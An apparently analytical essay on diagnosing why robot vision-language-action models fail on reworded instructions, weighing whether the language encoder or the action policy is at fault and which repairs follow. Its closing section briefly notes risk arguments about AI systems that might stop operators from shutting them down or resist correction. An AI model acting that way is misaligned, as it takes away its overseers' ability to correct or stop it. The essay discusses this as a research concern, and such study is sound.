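It is tempting to conclude that the encoder was at fault. But in a robot this simple, the result was certain in advance. Call the canonical instruction x. The policy receives words only through the encoding, so the third run follows the rule

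π(a | s, e(x)) = Π(a | s, x)

and the right-hand side is just the first run again. The swap has to succeed as often as the canonical instruction does, whatever went wrong with the paraphrase. It would work equally well if the encoding had drifted by a hair and an oversensitive policy had fallen apart.

The test is more informative when the words can influence the arm by several routes and the engineer corrects only one. If the failure disappears, that route must carry most of the influence. As a control, the engineer can send another task's encoding down the same route and see whether the arm switches to that task.

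A second control is to repeat the failed run without swapping anything, since some failures go away by chance. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, reran 390 failed episodes from three VLAs with a new random seed, and 28% of the reruns succeeded.

### Swapping features in VLA-Adapter

Yin and Zhang used LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks that all start from the same scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. They trained the action modules of three VLAs on canonical instructions, then tested the models on 4,092 rewordings from a benchmark that Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) introduced in *LIBERO-Para*.

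| Model | Success, canonical | Success, reworded | Retrieval score | Gap closed by the best single-layer swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 46.8% | 0.675 | 96.8% |
| SmolVLA | 72.0% | 4.5% | 0.516 | 10.5% |
| π0.5 | 93.0% | 73.6% | 0.941 | 31.3% |

To get the retrieval score, Yin and Zhang compared the movement a model planned for a reworded instruction with the movements it planned for each of the ten canonical instructions from the same view. The score is the share of cases in which the closest of the ten movements belonged to the requested task, and guessing would give 0.1. Rewording an instruction also changed the planned movement much less than replacing it with an instruction for a different task. In VLA-Adapter, the change was 2.75 times as large for a different task as for a rewording.

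They conclude that task information survives inside the models. Some of it must, because the arm can't respond to a request that the encoder has erased. But they calculated these scores from planned movements, which are the policy's output, so the scores reflect the encoder and the policy together.

The scores also give some indication of how the models failed. VLA-Adapter's planned movement was closest to that of another task in nearly a third of cases. SmolVLA's planned movement was closest to that of the right task about half the time, but the model completed fewer than 5% of the reworded tasks, so many of its failures probably began as poor attempts at the right task. This evidence is weak because the views all came from the start of a run, and the closest of the ten movements may still be quite different from the planned one.

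Yin and Zhang ran their swap test, which raised success from 60% to 96%, on VLA-Adapter. In this system, the language model Qwen passes features to a separate policy of 24 blocks. They corrected only the features entering the last block, while the first 23 still worked from the paraphrase. This closed 96.8% of the gap between the two planned movements. Inserting features from a different task instead shifted the planned movement towards that task.

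This result shows that nearly all of the instruction's control over the arm passes through one place, even though the paraphrase could also have influenced the arm through the earlier blocks. In the other two models, the best single-layer swap closed only 10.5% of the gap (SmolVLA) and 31.3% (π0.5), which suggests that the instruction acts through many layers at once. For those models, a single-layer swap can't separate a faulty encoder from a faulty policy, even roughly.

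### Removing the effect of wording

Two more experiments changed what VLA-Adapter's policy received. In the first, Yin and Zhang looked for a pattern in how rewording an instruction shifts Qwen's features. Features are lists of numbers, so the shift from a canonical instruction to its paraphrase has a direction. They used eight tasks to estimate 32 directions that separate canonical instructions from paraphrases, then removed those directions from the features for the two remaining tasks.

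This cut the average gap between planned movements from 0.436 to 0.228, while removing 32 random directions left it at 0.439. Successes rose from 11 to 18 out of 20 full runs. With so few runs, the size of the improvement is quite uncertain, but the comparison with random directions makes it unlikely that just any similar disturbance would have helped.

In the second experiment, Yin and Zhang gave Qwen a fixed dummy image in place of the camera image it normally processes with the instruction. The policy kept its other view of the scene. Success on the full set of rewordings rose from 46.8% to 61.6%, so some of the failures come from the way Qwen combines words and images.

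Their redesign avoids this mixing. A separate language model, T5, encodes the instruction without seeing the image, and Qwen receives the sentence "perform the task" every time. The policy learns from the same canonical demonstrations as before. Success on reworded instructions rose from 46.82% to 70.94%, and success on canonical ones stayed at about 98%.

Adding T5 while leaving the instruction in Qwen barely helped, with success at 47.31%. Yin and Zhang found out why by giving the two encoders conflicting instructions. Success fell to 5% when Qwen received the wrong task, but only to 44% when T5 did, so the policy had learned to depend on Qwen. Both encoders identified every task correctly during training, so nothing in the demonstrations would have taught the policy to rely on the encoder that copes better with new wording.

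### Two readings of the same swap

Yin and Zhang blame the policy, but they also call the joint encoding of image and wording the root cause of the shifts in Qwen's features. This places at least part of the fault with the encoder.

There is strong evidence that the fault is in the encoder. The feature swap, the removal of wording directions and the dummy image all helped without any change to the policy's weights. The redesign did involve training a new policy, but VLA-Adapter's policy is normally trained from scratch anyway, so the main differences were where the language features came from and how they reached the policy. Yin and Zhang also built a small model, ParaVLA, which succeeded on 91% of paraphrases with T5 as its encoder. When they replaced T5 with SmolVLM's language decoder and kept the same design, success on paraphrases fell to 41%, although success on canonical instructions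 was still 85%.

Some evidence also points to the policy. Kim and colleagues tested a version of π0.5 in which they trained only the action module and kept the pretrained vision-language model frozen. If training on a few fixed sentences had damaged the encoder's understanding of language, this version should have handled paraphrases well. Its success rate still halved, from 78.6% to 39.1%. Protecting the encoder clearly wasn't enough to prevent the drop, although this version was also weaker to begin with, so the comparison isn't clean.

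An encoder is not necessarily defective when it gives two phrasings different encodings. Kim and colleagues reworded "turn on the stove" as "carefully turn on the stove", and a good robot might treat the two slightly differently, which it couldn't do if the encoder discarded all differences in wording. It is reasonable to expect the policy to learn which differences matter, but it had little chance to do so from ten sentences.

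### A contract for the encoding

To say that a module failed, we need to know what it was supposed to do, and a goal encoder's job is rarely written down. An engineer could write a contract stating what the encoder must deliver and what the policy must handle.

Suppose, to simplify, that encodings are points on a line, with the canonical encoding for red at 0 and the one for blue at 10. The user asks for the red cup in new words. Here are two possible contracts:

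- Under the strict-encoder contract, the encoder must place every rewording within 1 of the canonical encoding, and the policy must handle anything in that range.
- Under the tolerant-policy contract, the encoder must only place a rewording nearer to the right task than to any other, and the policy must carry out whichever task is nearest.

| Where the encoding lands | What the policy does | At fault under the strict-encoder contract | At fault under the tolerant-policy contract |
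|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Fumbles | Policy | Policy |
| 3 | Fumbles | Encoder | Policy |
| 10 | Fetches the blue cup | Encoder | Encoder |

Replacing the encoding with 0 would fix the failure in every row, including the first, where the policy is at fault under both contracts. The swap shows a sufficient repair, but it can't show which module broke its contract unless someone has stated the contract.

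The bottom row is a substituted encoding, and it is hard to think of a sensible contract under which the encoder would not be at fault. The middle row is a drifted encoding, where fault depends on the contract chosen. Since VLA-Adapter's features usually still identified the right task, many of its failures seem to belong in the middle row. Yin and Zhang's verdict then follows from something like the tolerant-policy contract. An engineer who holds the encoder to a stricter standard could accept all their measurements and still reject the verdict.

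Other repairs can work too, which is another reason not to infer where the fault lies from which repair fixes it. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, studied OpenVLA, a single language model that outputs actions the same way it outputs words, so it has no separate action module that could be at fault. Rewording the instructions lowered its success rate by 38 percentage points on one set of tasks. After extra training on 210 phrasings, it did slightly better with paraphrases than with canonical instructions, though the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. A control model given the same amount of extra training on canonical instructions still lost 32 points with paraphrases.

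This makes it hard to accept Yin and Zhang's claim that the root cause is architectural, at least for VLAs in general, because the architecture stayed the same here. But OpenVLA is a different model, and a problem can be fixable by changing either the architecture or the training data.

The best place to intervene in an experiment may not be the best place to make a repair. On a smaller set of 100 runs, VLA-Adapter originally succeeded with 56% of paraphrases. When Yin and Zhang trained only the last block, where the swap had worked well, success fell to 34%. Training the whole policy with T5 instead raised it to 75%.

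### Another task, or no task at all?

Whether a failure counts as goal misgeneralization depends on what the robot did instead of its task. Swap tests and success rates don't show what it did, so someone has to look at the robot's movements.

Kim and colleagues came closest to locating the fault for paraphrased instructions. They tested seven versions of VLAs on their 4,092 rewordings, and success fell by between 22.8 and 51.9 percentage points. For each task, they averaged the paths of the robot's hand in successful runs, then measured how far each failed path was from this average, using a method that allows for differences in speed. They classed a failure as "near" if its path was no further from the average than the furthest successful path, and as "far" otherwise.

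Between 79.5% and 95.5% of failures were far from the right path. For VLA-Adapter, about 46 of every 100 runs succeeded, 4 failed near that path and 50 failed far from it. Kim and colleagues describe the far failures as errors in identifying the task rather than carrying it out.

That goes beyond what was measured. A path could count as far from the right one whether the robot competently carried out another task or wandered, froze or knocked something over. The category usefully excludes small slips during the correct task, but it includes both goal misgeneralization and most capability failures.

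To separate these possibilities, researchers could compare each far path with successful paths for the other nine tasks, since all ten tasks share a starting scene. A close match would be good evidence that the robot had carried out one of the other tasks, especially if the final state of the scene also matched.

Kim and colleagues have indirect evidence that robots pursued the wrong target. Success fell most when a rewording gave an object a different name, such as "range" for "stove", and was 19.8 to 51 points lower than when the rewording kept the name. Li and colleagues' paraphrases, which preserved references to objects, had a much smaller effect. On LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA-OFT, a stronger version of OpenVLA, lost about 10 points with Li and colleagues' paraphrases and about 33 with Kim and colleagues'. A robot that doesn't connect "range" with the stove may well go to something else, but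 it may also do nothing sensible.

Chen and colleagues' counts for π0.5 distinguish performing another task from moving incoherently, but the counts are not broken down this way for paraphrases alone. The proportion of competent wrong deliveries under paraphrase is therefore unknown. A result like the 38 blue cups is possible, and VLA-Adapter's planned movements suggest that something similar happens, but nobody has shown that it is typical.

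Some failures on paraphrases may also not be misreadings. Kim and colleagues' rewordings of "turn on the stove" include "Is the stove heating up?" and "The stove is still off". A robot that does nothing in response to a question may not have misunderstood it. Models succeeded on about 48% of such questions and hints, compared with 83% when the action part of the instruction stayed the same. Fifteen people checked a sample of 205 rewordings, and a majority accepted all but one as requests for the original behaviour. But when a member of Li's team judged 240 of the team's own paraphrases, 78 seemed to change the task, although excluding them made little difference to the results. A contract for the encoder would have to specify which sentences it covers.

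### Instructions about how to move

Park and colleagues studied a different kind of instruction, one that describes how to do a task ("grasp the carrot by its green end") rather than what to do ("put the carrot on the plate"). They collected failed runs from five VLAs and wrote a correction for each failure with the help of another AI model. They also produced an inverted version of each correction, with the opposite advice.

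| Models | Succeeded on a retry | Succeeded with the correction | Succeeded with the inverted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three general VLAs | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Two VLAs designed to follow instructions better | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

Correct advice did no better than a simple retry, and it wasn't clearly better than inverted advice for any model. The retry used a new random seed while the other runs kept the old one, which may explain some of the retry's lead. This doesn't affect the comparison between correct and inverted advice, since both used the old seed.

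Park and colleagues then tested whether the arm ended up further left when a correction said "left" than when its inverted version said "right". It did in about 53% of cases, where chance would give 50%. After they trained the models on sentences describing each stage of a movement, the figure rose to about 84%. The new training made the arm respond to directions, though it didn't consistently raise the success rate.

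These results show that a VLA can process a sentence without its meaning affecting the arm much. We can't tell from them how often a failing robot was competently performing another task, because Park and colleagues mainly counted successes and compared directions.

A swap test would be hard to apply here because it needs a recorded encoding that is known to work, and none exists for a kind of sentence the robot has never followed. In another test, Park and colleagues told the robots which end of a carrot to grasp. In the runs where the publicly released models completed the task, they grasped the requested end 54.5% of the time, about what a robot that ignored the request would achieve. An engineer could not pick one of those runs and assume its encoding meant "green end".

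Measuring a model's attention doesn't show whether the fault is in the encoder or the policy either. In one of the five VLAs, the component that passes language to the action module gave a correction slightly more attention than the original task instruction, yet the model made no clear use of corrections.

### When nothing was misread

Some robots hardly use their instructions. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave several VLAs a blank instruction. On a set of tasks that involve picking up a named object, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as it had with the original instruction. The researchers then asked for a different object that was also in the scene, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to fetch the original object.

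A robot that fetches soup regardless of the instruction has learned to associate the scene with soup. Its failure is more like the one in CoinRun than like mistaking one request for another.

A swap test is quite good at detecting a policy that ignores z. For such a policy, π(a | s, z) is the same for every z, so replacing the encoding changes nothing. If even the correct encoding has no effect, the immediate problem is in how the policy uses its input, although the encoder could have problems too.

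Fei and colleagues conclude that VLAs largely disregard language, but Li and colleagues show that this depends on the tasks and the model. They gave a robot the instruction for a different task and measured how often it still completed the original one. From this they calculated the share of success that depends on the instruction:

language share = (success with the right instruction − success with the wrong one) / success with the right instruction

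OpenVLA-OFT retrieved the original object about 98% of the time when the instruction named it and 96% of the time when the instruction named another, so its language share on those tasks was 2%. On LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't indicate the task, its share was 100%. The original OpenVLA had a share of at least 97% on every set of tasks. The measure is an upper limit, because a wrong instruction can mislead a robot as well as deprive it of the right one.

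Paraphrases reduced success only where the language share was high. This makes sense, since rewording an instruction can't affect a robot that ignores it. Good results on paraphrases may therefore mean either that the robot understands many phrasings or that it ignores the instruction altogether.

Robustness to new wording isn't very closely related to robustness to other changes either. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports success rates between 51% and 82% on the LIBERO-Para rewordings. The model with the best average on LIBERO-Plus, which mostly changes the scene, the cameras or the robot, ranked only fourth on rewordings.

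The clearest case of an unused instruction comes from Yin and Zhang's trial on a real robot. VLA-Adapter made the same motion whichever of six tasks they requested, and it failed all 30 runs with canonical instructions and all 30 with paraphrases. Their redesigned version succeeded in 50% of runs with canonical instructions and 40% with paraphrases. The improvement is impressive, but it doesn't show whether the original model misread paraphrases, because that model couldn't follow the canonical instructions either.

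### Repairing one part of a captioning system

Engineers had faced these difficulties before VLAs existed. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) studied a system that captions photographs. A visual detector lists words for what is in the picture, a language model turns the words into possible captions, and a reranker chooses the best one. The researchers paid online workers to correct the output of one component, ran the rest of the system on the corrected output, and asked workers to judge the new captions.

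| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions | Gain over the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% |

The results surprised the system's designers, who had expected improving the detector to help more than improving the reranker. The swaps showed where better components would raise caption quality, and they cost a total of $1,850 for 1,000 images.

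One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the picture. The detector had suggested "blender" with a fairly low score, the language model had built an odd sentence around the word, and the reranker had chosen that sentence. Nushi and colleagues argue that such errors are too entangled for anyone to isolate each component's contribution.

Some corrections made the captions worse. In a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. When workers removed "computer", the language model gave a low probability to a bear in glasses, and the new caption described a person instead. Across all the pictures, correcting the detector's words for activities reduced the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%.

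The same could happen to a robot whose encoder and policy learned together. Suppose the encoder always confuses "navy" with "black", and the policy has learned to compensate. If an engineer then swaps in a corrected encoder but leaves the policy unchanged, the robot will start bringing the wrong cup, even though the original encoder was wrong by any ordinary standard.

In the captioning system, the three separate gains add up to 48%, close to the 50% from correcting everything. Separate gains won't always add up this way. In the middle row of the contract table, either a more consistent encoder or a more tolerant policy would fix the failure. Each repair would be credited with the full gain, so the credits would add up to 200%. In another system, both parts might need repair before anything improved, so neither repair would be credited with any gain on its own.

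Nushi and colleagues' method requires people to read and correct what passes between components. They can do this with a list of words, and could do it with the sentences that the orchestrator sends to the action model in a robot like Gemini Robotics 1.5, but nobody can look at a vector and write a better one. Yin and Zhang had to take a working vector from another run, which limits their test to requests that have a canonical version.

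### Stating the rules first

Another approach is to write down a rule for each module and count how often the module breaks it. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) does this for systems made of several neural networks. The rules, called metamorphic relations, describe how a change to a module's input should affect its output. For example, adding fog to a photograph shouldn't make new objects appear. The method doesn't require knowing each module's correct output, which is often unavailable.

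The method compares an ordinary run with one on altered input and checks every module's rules. The system fails a test if any module breaks a rule. Each module i then gets a failure contribution and a share of the blame:

FC_i = (failed tests in which module i breaks a rule) / (all failed tests)

α_i = FC_i / (sum of FC over all modules)

To apply the method to the cup robot, we need rules for the encoder and the policy. One simple rule for both is that rewording a request must not change the output. Each test compares one of the 100 reworded requests with the canonical instruction, and we assume that the policy never drops a cup. In 40 tests, the encoding changes from red to blue and the delivery changes with it. Both modules break the rule in all 40 failed tests, so the method assigns half the blame to each.

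But we could judge the policy by a different rule, that it must deliver the same cup whenever two runs have the same encoding. The policy always meets this standard, so under this rule the fault is entirely in the encoder.

| Rule for the policy | Encoder's share of the blame | Policy's share |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording must not change the cup | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same encoding must produce the same cup | 1 | 0 |

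The robot behaves identically in both rows. Each rule defines what the encoder and the policy are responsible for, and that determines their shares of the fault. The second rule seems fairer here, because the policy never receives the two wordings and so can't compare them.

Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that the rules may be incomplete, so an early error can go unnoticed and cause a visible failure later. They also acknowledge that the records show which modules misbehaved together, but not whether one caused another to misbehave. Their calculation assumes that the effects of different alterations are independent, which they warn may be false in tightly coupled systems. An encoder and policy trained together are an example of such a system.

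Their experiments don't yet show that the method can handle these problems. They tested it on a group of image classifiers and estimated each one's accuracy to within about 2 percentage points, but the classifiers worked independently, so no error could pass from one to another. They also tested a vision system for railway vehicles, in which an object detector sends signs and signals to specialized classifiers. For images with altered brightness, they reported shares of blame of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.20. Shares calculated by the formula should add up to 1, but these add up to 1.05, so it is safer to treat them as a ranking of the modules.

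The method's advantage over a swap test is that engineers must set a standard before they count failures. If Yin and Zhang had first specified how far a paraphrase could shift Qwen's features, and how the policy had to act when the features stayed within that limit, their measurements could have shown which module failed to meet its specification. Someone else might still have objected to the limit they chose.

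## Which repair follows from each attribution?

An engineer who wants the cup robot to make fewer mistakes could improve the encoder or the policy. If the encoder read all 100 reworded requests as red, the policy would still fail 5% of the time. Perfecting the policy instead would make the robot always deliver the encoded cup, but the encoder would still misread 40 of the requests.

| Repair | Red cup delivered | Blue cup delivered | Nothing delivered |
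|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 38 | 5 |
| Perfect encoder | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| Perfect policy | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Both | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The perfect policy turns the five failed deliveries into three right ones and two wrong ones. If a right cup is worth 1, no cup is worth 0 and a wrong cup is worth −c, the total changes by 3 − 2c, so the perfect policy does harm when c is above 1.5. More generally, if the encoder reads a share q of requests correctly, a more skilful policy does harm when c is above q/(1 − q). For an encoder that is right 90% of the time, the threshold is 9. A mistake that serious is rare when fetching cups but possible when fetching medicine.

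Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) make the same argument about AI systems in general in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They consider a system that plans with a learned transition model, which predicts what each action will do, and a learned reward model, which scores the predicted results. A better transition model will usually reduce capability failures. But if the reward model is systematically biased, better predictions let the system plan more competently towards the wrong goal. They conclude that the usual ways of improving generalization may be "ineffective or harmful" in such cases.

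In the cup robot, the policy corresponds roughly to the transition model and the encoder to the reward model. Ngo and colleagues place the error in one component and still describe the system as misgeneralizing, so we can apply their warning without choosing between the two descriptions, as long as we know which component is wrong.

### More varied wording

If the encoder is at fault, the obvious repair is to train it on more phrasings. Li and colleagues ran the best-controlled test of this, using 210 phrasings for extra training. They kept OpenVLA's original demonstrations and changed only the sentence attached to each one. They then trained for 2,000 steps, which took about an hour, using LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added weights.

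| Version of OpenVLA | Canonical instructions | Paraphrases | Paraphrases withheld from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| Extra training, canonical wording | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% |
| Extra training, varied wording | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |

The withheld phrasings were in a different style, with polite openings and filler words, so the model had done more than memorize a longer list of sentences. However, a language model wrote all of these phrasings, and real users may be less predictable. Typos and odd capitalization, which the training didn't cover, still seemed to lower success by about 7 points.

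To check that the retrained model still used its instructions, Li and colleagues gave it the instruction for a different task. It completed the original task in only 2.8% of runs, compared with 2.4% before retraining, so the instruction still controlled what it did.

*CoTinyVLA* (2026), a paper on a VLA with fewer than a billion parameters, reports a similar benefit. Its training expanded 40 instructions into 800 and used a paraphrase 80% of the time. Without the paraphrases, the model's score on reworded instructions fell by 12.3 points, while its scores on six other kinds of disturbance didn't change.

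Training on varied wording doesn't always solve the problem. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) tested a version of the VLA π0 whose training included rephrased instructions. They found that the rephrasings raised success on naturally worded requests by a fifth. But the robot's success rate still fell from 69% to 8% when the instruction "purple eggplant goes on the sponge" omitted the word "purple".

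### Training for the same actions

Someone who blames the policy might instead train it to respond the same way to inputs that mean the same thing. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this with π0 in *RobustVLA*. They altered the instructions and camera images without changing the task, and trained the model to still produce the demonstrated movement. They also trained it to cope with small errors in the movements.

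Because some alterations are much more harmful than others, the method chooses which one to practise at each step. It picks the alteration i with the highest value of

r(i) + α√(log n / n_i)

Here r(i) is how much alteration i increases the training error, n is the number of steps so far, and n_i is how many times training has used that alteration. The constant α controls how strongly the method favours rarely used alterations.

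| Change to the instruction | π0 | Random alterations | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 78.7% | 78.8% | 91.3% |
| Different sentence structure | 84.7% | 72.3% | 93.9% |
| Ambiguous or distracting prompts | 79.2% | 56.7% | 80.2% |

The gains on reworded instructions are large, but their cause is hard to isolate. Guo and colleagues removed the input training, the movement training and the selection rule, one at a time. Each time, success on reworded instructions fell back to roughly π0's original level. The gains seem to depend on all three parts, including one that has nothing to do with language.

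The training objective constrains only the final actions. The model could satisfy it by encoding paraphrases more consistently or by producing the right actions despite inconsistent encodings, so a repair aimed at the policy may work partly by changing the encoder.

If the engineer freezes the encoder and trains only the policy, the policy can learn to tolerate drifted encodings, but it can't tell a substituted encoding for blue from a genuine one. Suppose users make 100 reworded requests for the red cup and 20 requests for the blue cup, and the encoder reads all the blue requests correctly. The policy then receives 60 blue encodings, 40 of them from people who want red. Training it to maximize correct deliveries would teach it to fetch the red cup every time. Correct deliveries would rise from 76 to 95 out of 120, but nobody who asked for the blue cup would get it.

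### Situations that separate two goals

If the whole system has learned the wrong goal, the remedy is to train it in situations where the right goal and the wrong one lead to different behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose finding these situations by looking for regret, which is the best achievable reward minus the reward the policy gets:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is a situation and V is the expected reward. For the canonical request, the cup robot's regret is 0. For "the crimson one", it scores 0 but could have scored 0.95, so its regret is 0.95. A second program, the adversary, searches for situations with high regret and feeds them back into training. It would therefore select "the crimson one" even if no one had guessed that the word was a problem.

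Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that minimizing worst-case regret works in the ideal case. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its reward is within ε of the best achievable for any mix of the situations covered.

A simulated mouse was trained in three kinds of maze. In two of them, ordinary training on random mazes produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the mazes distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. In CoinRun, 2% had been enough. When the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded with only 1% of such distinguishing mazes. These methods did less well when the mouse had to collect keys and open chests. The adversary often has to estimate the best achievable reward from the highest score so far, which is too low if the mouse has never done well. One regret-based method did worse than ordinary training for this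 reason.

Regret-based training also needs a reliable reward in unusual situations. For the cup robot, this means each odd phrase must be labelled with the cup it refers to. If someone mislabels a request for the blue cup as a request for the red one, a robot that understands the request correctly will have high regret, and the adversary would then keep selecting that mislabelled request.

This repair overlaps a lot with more varied wording, because reworded requests separate the right goal from the wrong one. Li and colleagues' paraphrases serve much the same purpose as the adversary's mazes, although the researchers chose the paraphrases in advance instead of searching for the worst ones.

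The choice of agent boundary matters more here. Suppose an engineer applied the regret method to the policy alone, with a frozen encoder. A blue encoding could come from a user who wants the blue cup or from one who wants the red cup. Always fetching the same cup, whether blue or red, gives a worst-case regret of 0.95. The policy achieves the lowest worst-case regret, 0.475, by choosing at random. Training the encoder and policy together avoids this absurd result.

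### Predicting the goal before training

Predicting which goal a course of training will produce would be better still. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* attempts this for 298 maze agents, trained to reach either one object or two in succession. Its method, latent policy gradients, gives each colour and shape a value. An object's value depends on the values of its features and on how readily agents learn about each feature. Training on an object raises its features' values until the object's value reaches a target.

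In a simplified example, all features are equally easy to learn and the target is 2. An agent learns to reach a red cross, then a black cross.

| Training so far | Red | Black | Cross | Value of red cross | Value of black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

The black cross starts the second stage with a value of 1, because the agent already values crosses. Training adds the missing 1, half to "black" and half to "cross". The agent ends up valuing the red cross more than the black cross it has just learned to reach.

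The real agents showed the same tendencies. Values from the first stage persisted, and a feature shared by both goals became more valuable while the new feature gained less than it otherwise would have. When the researchers fitted the method only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the preferences of two-stage agents fairly well. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to matter only a little.

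This suggests that training a robot on a new goal may leave the old one in place. But the study covers only mazes, with one network design and one training run per agent. Nobody knows yet whether the method would work for robots that follow written instructions.

### Checks between the encoder and the policy

An engineer could also leave both modules unchanged and check what passes between them. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) attach an evaluator to agents that set their own targets. The evaluator learns by observation, so neither the agent nor the part that generates targets has to change.

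The thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* describes an evaluator that estimates how many steps the agent needs to reach a target. The estimate is 0 at the target, infinite if the episode ends before the agent gets there, and otherwise 1 plus the estimate from the next state. The agent can then reject targets it is unlikely ever to reach. Training must also include impossible targets, because an evaluator trained only on targets the agent reached may wrongly rate others as reachable.

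In one test, an agent had to find a sword and a shield before fighting a monster. About 3% of the targets it generated were impossible, and about 5% were no longer reachable. For example, a target might require the agent to have no sword after it had picked one up and couldn't drop it. With the evaluator, the agent pursued such targets less often and did better on unfamiliar tasks.

This would not prevent any of the 38 blue deliveries, because the evaluator tests whether the robot can reach a target, and the blue cup is on the table. It might catch a drifted encoding that corresponded to no cup.

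A check must use the user's words to catch a substituted encoding. Suppose a second encoder reads 90% of requests correctly, makes errors independently of the first, and also mistakes red only for blue. The two would agree on red 54 times, agree on blue 4 times and disagree 42 times. If the robot asks the user to repeat the request in the canonical wording whenever they disagree, it will deliver about 91 red cups and 4 blue ones.

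However, independent errors may be hard to get. Li and colleagues tried something similar by giving OpenVLA three paraphrases of the instruction at every step and carrying out the resulting movement that was closest to the other two. This method succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 48% for a single paraphrase and 86% for the canonical instruction. They explain that averaging several readings removes random errors but not shared ones.

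Reading the goal back to the user is simpler. Before moving, the robot says "blue cup?" and 40 users say no. If they then use the canonical wording, the robot delivers about 95 red cups. Even with a penalty of 0.1 for each of the 100 confirmations, the total is 85, above the original 57. This also catches confident misreadings, which a robot that asks only when unsure would miss. But the words it reads back must come from the encoding the policy receives. If a separate language model paraphrases the request, it could say "red cup" while the arm reaches for the blue one.

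### Asking for help too late

Confirming every request would be tedious, so the robot could instead ask only when something seems wrong. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. Their main agent had trained with the coin in its usual place. It could ask for help from an expert agent that had trained with coins in many places, and would then take the action the expert chose.

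In the first setup, the agent asked an expert for help when it was unsure which action to take. This always worked better than no help, but the agent mostly asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met a coin in the middle of the level. Asking at random moments worked considerably better because the expert could step in before the mistake.

Trinh and colleagues also used an anomaly detector, a program that flags unusual inputs, on the agent's internal features. With the detector, the agent asked for help throughout the level, but no more often when the coin appeared, and it did about as well as when it asked at random.

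To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained controllers in the test levels to decide when to ask. The controller given the raw image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible, and never when it wasn't. The controller given only the agent's internal features asked more often when the coin was absent, because it had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. The researchers suggest that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all, in which case no method based on those features could detect that the coin had moved.

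The cup robot's policy has the same problem in a more extreme form. A substituted encoding is completely familiar to the policy, so its input gives no sign of an error until the user complains. The encoder would have to flag the error, and some evidence suggests that a VLA's confidence is a poor guide to whether the wording is familiar. When Li and colleagues gave OpenVLA its canonical instruction and three paraphrases, its confidence was highest for the canonical one only 37% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

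### Repairs without a diagnosis

Each attribution so far has suggested a sensible repair, but that repair isn't the only option. Watts and Cui improved their robots without changing any weights or deciding which part was at fault. They scored thousands of phrasings, some by running them in simulation and others by how closely the robot's planned gripper movements matched an expert's. A language model then turned the results into 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" and never writing "dish". Before the robot moved, another language model rewrote each instruction once to follow these rules.

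On 12 new tasks, this raised π0's success rate from about 25% by around 4 to 6 percentage points, a relative gain of 16 to 27%. π0.5's success rate rose from 93.6% to 97.8% on tasks it had been trained on and didn't change on others. Watts and Cui write that finding the cause of the sensitivity would be the most valuable next step, so they don't think the repair revealed it.

Yin and Zhang blamed the policy, but they redesigned the robot with a different language encoder. Engineers can repair a fault in one module by changing another, as long as the information they need is still available in the module they change.

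Practical limits often determine which repair is used. A company that trained a VLA can spend an hour fine-tuning it on paraphrased instructions. A customer without access to the weights can't do that, but can add a rewriter that rephrases each instruction before it reaches the robot, with a delay of roughly 4 to 20 seconds per instruction. If different suppliers maintain the encoder and the policy, the quickest repair may be the one that doesn't require both to cooperate.

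Attribution still matters, because a wrong one can waste a lot of work. Watts and Cui found a 21-point gap between tasks with familiar object names and tasks with unfamiliar ones, but the gap shrank to 3 points when they searched for the best wording of each task. An engineer who saw only the first result could easily mistake the gap for a lack of skill with new objects and start collecting demonstrations, most of which the robot wouldn't need.

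The effort is also wasted if a policy ignores its encoding and the engineer improves the encoder.

A wrong attribution does harm when it leads to a repair that makes the robot better at acting on an error or hides the error in an average. In the cup example, the perfect policy acts more reliably on the encoder's misreadings, which raises wrong deliveries from 38 to 40. The policy that learned to fetch red for every blue encoding hides the misreadings in an average. If the encoder's supplier later fixes every misreading, that policy will still bring the red cup when the user wants blue.

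## Which claims about risk depend on the attribution?

AI safety researchers usually discuss goal misgeneralization as part of an argument about danger. Langosco and colleagues present the coin example and then, in the same introduction, consider AI systems that might stop their operators from shutting them down. Arguments of this kind tend to combine four claims:

- A system that competently pursues a wrong goal can do more harm than one that fumbles.
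- Making the system more capable will not cure the problem.
- A clearer instruction will not correct it.
- The system has a lasting wrong goal, and therefore a reason to resist correction.

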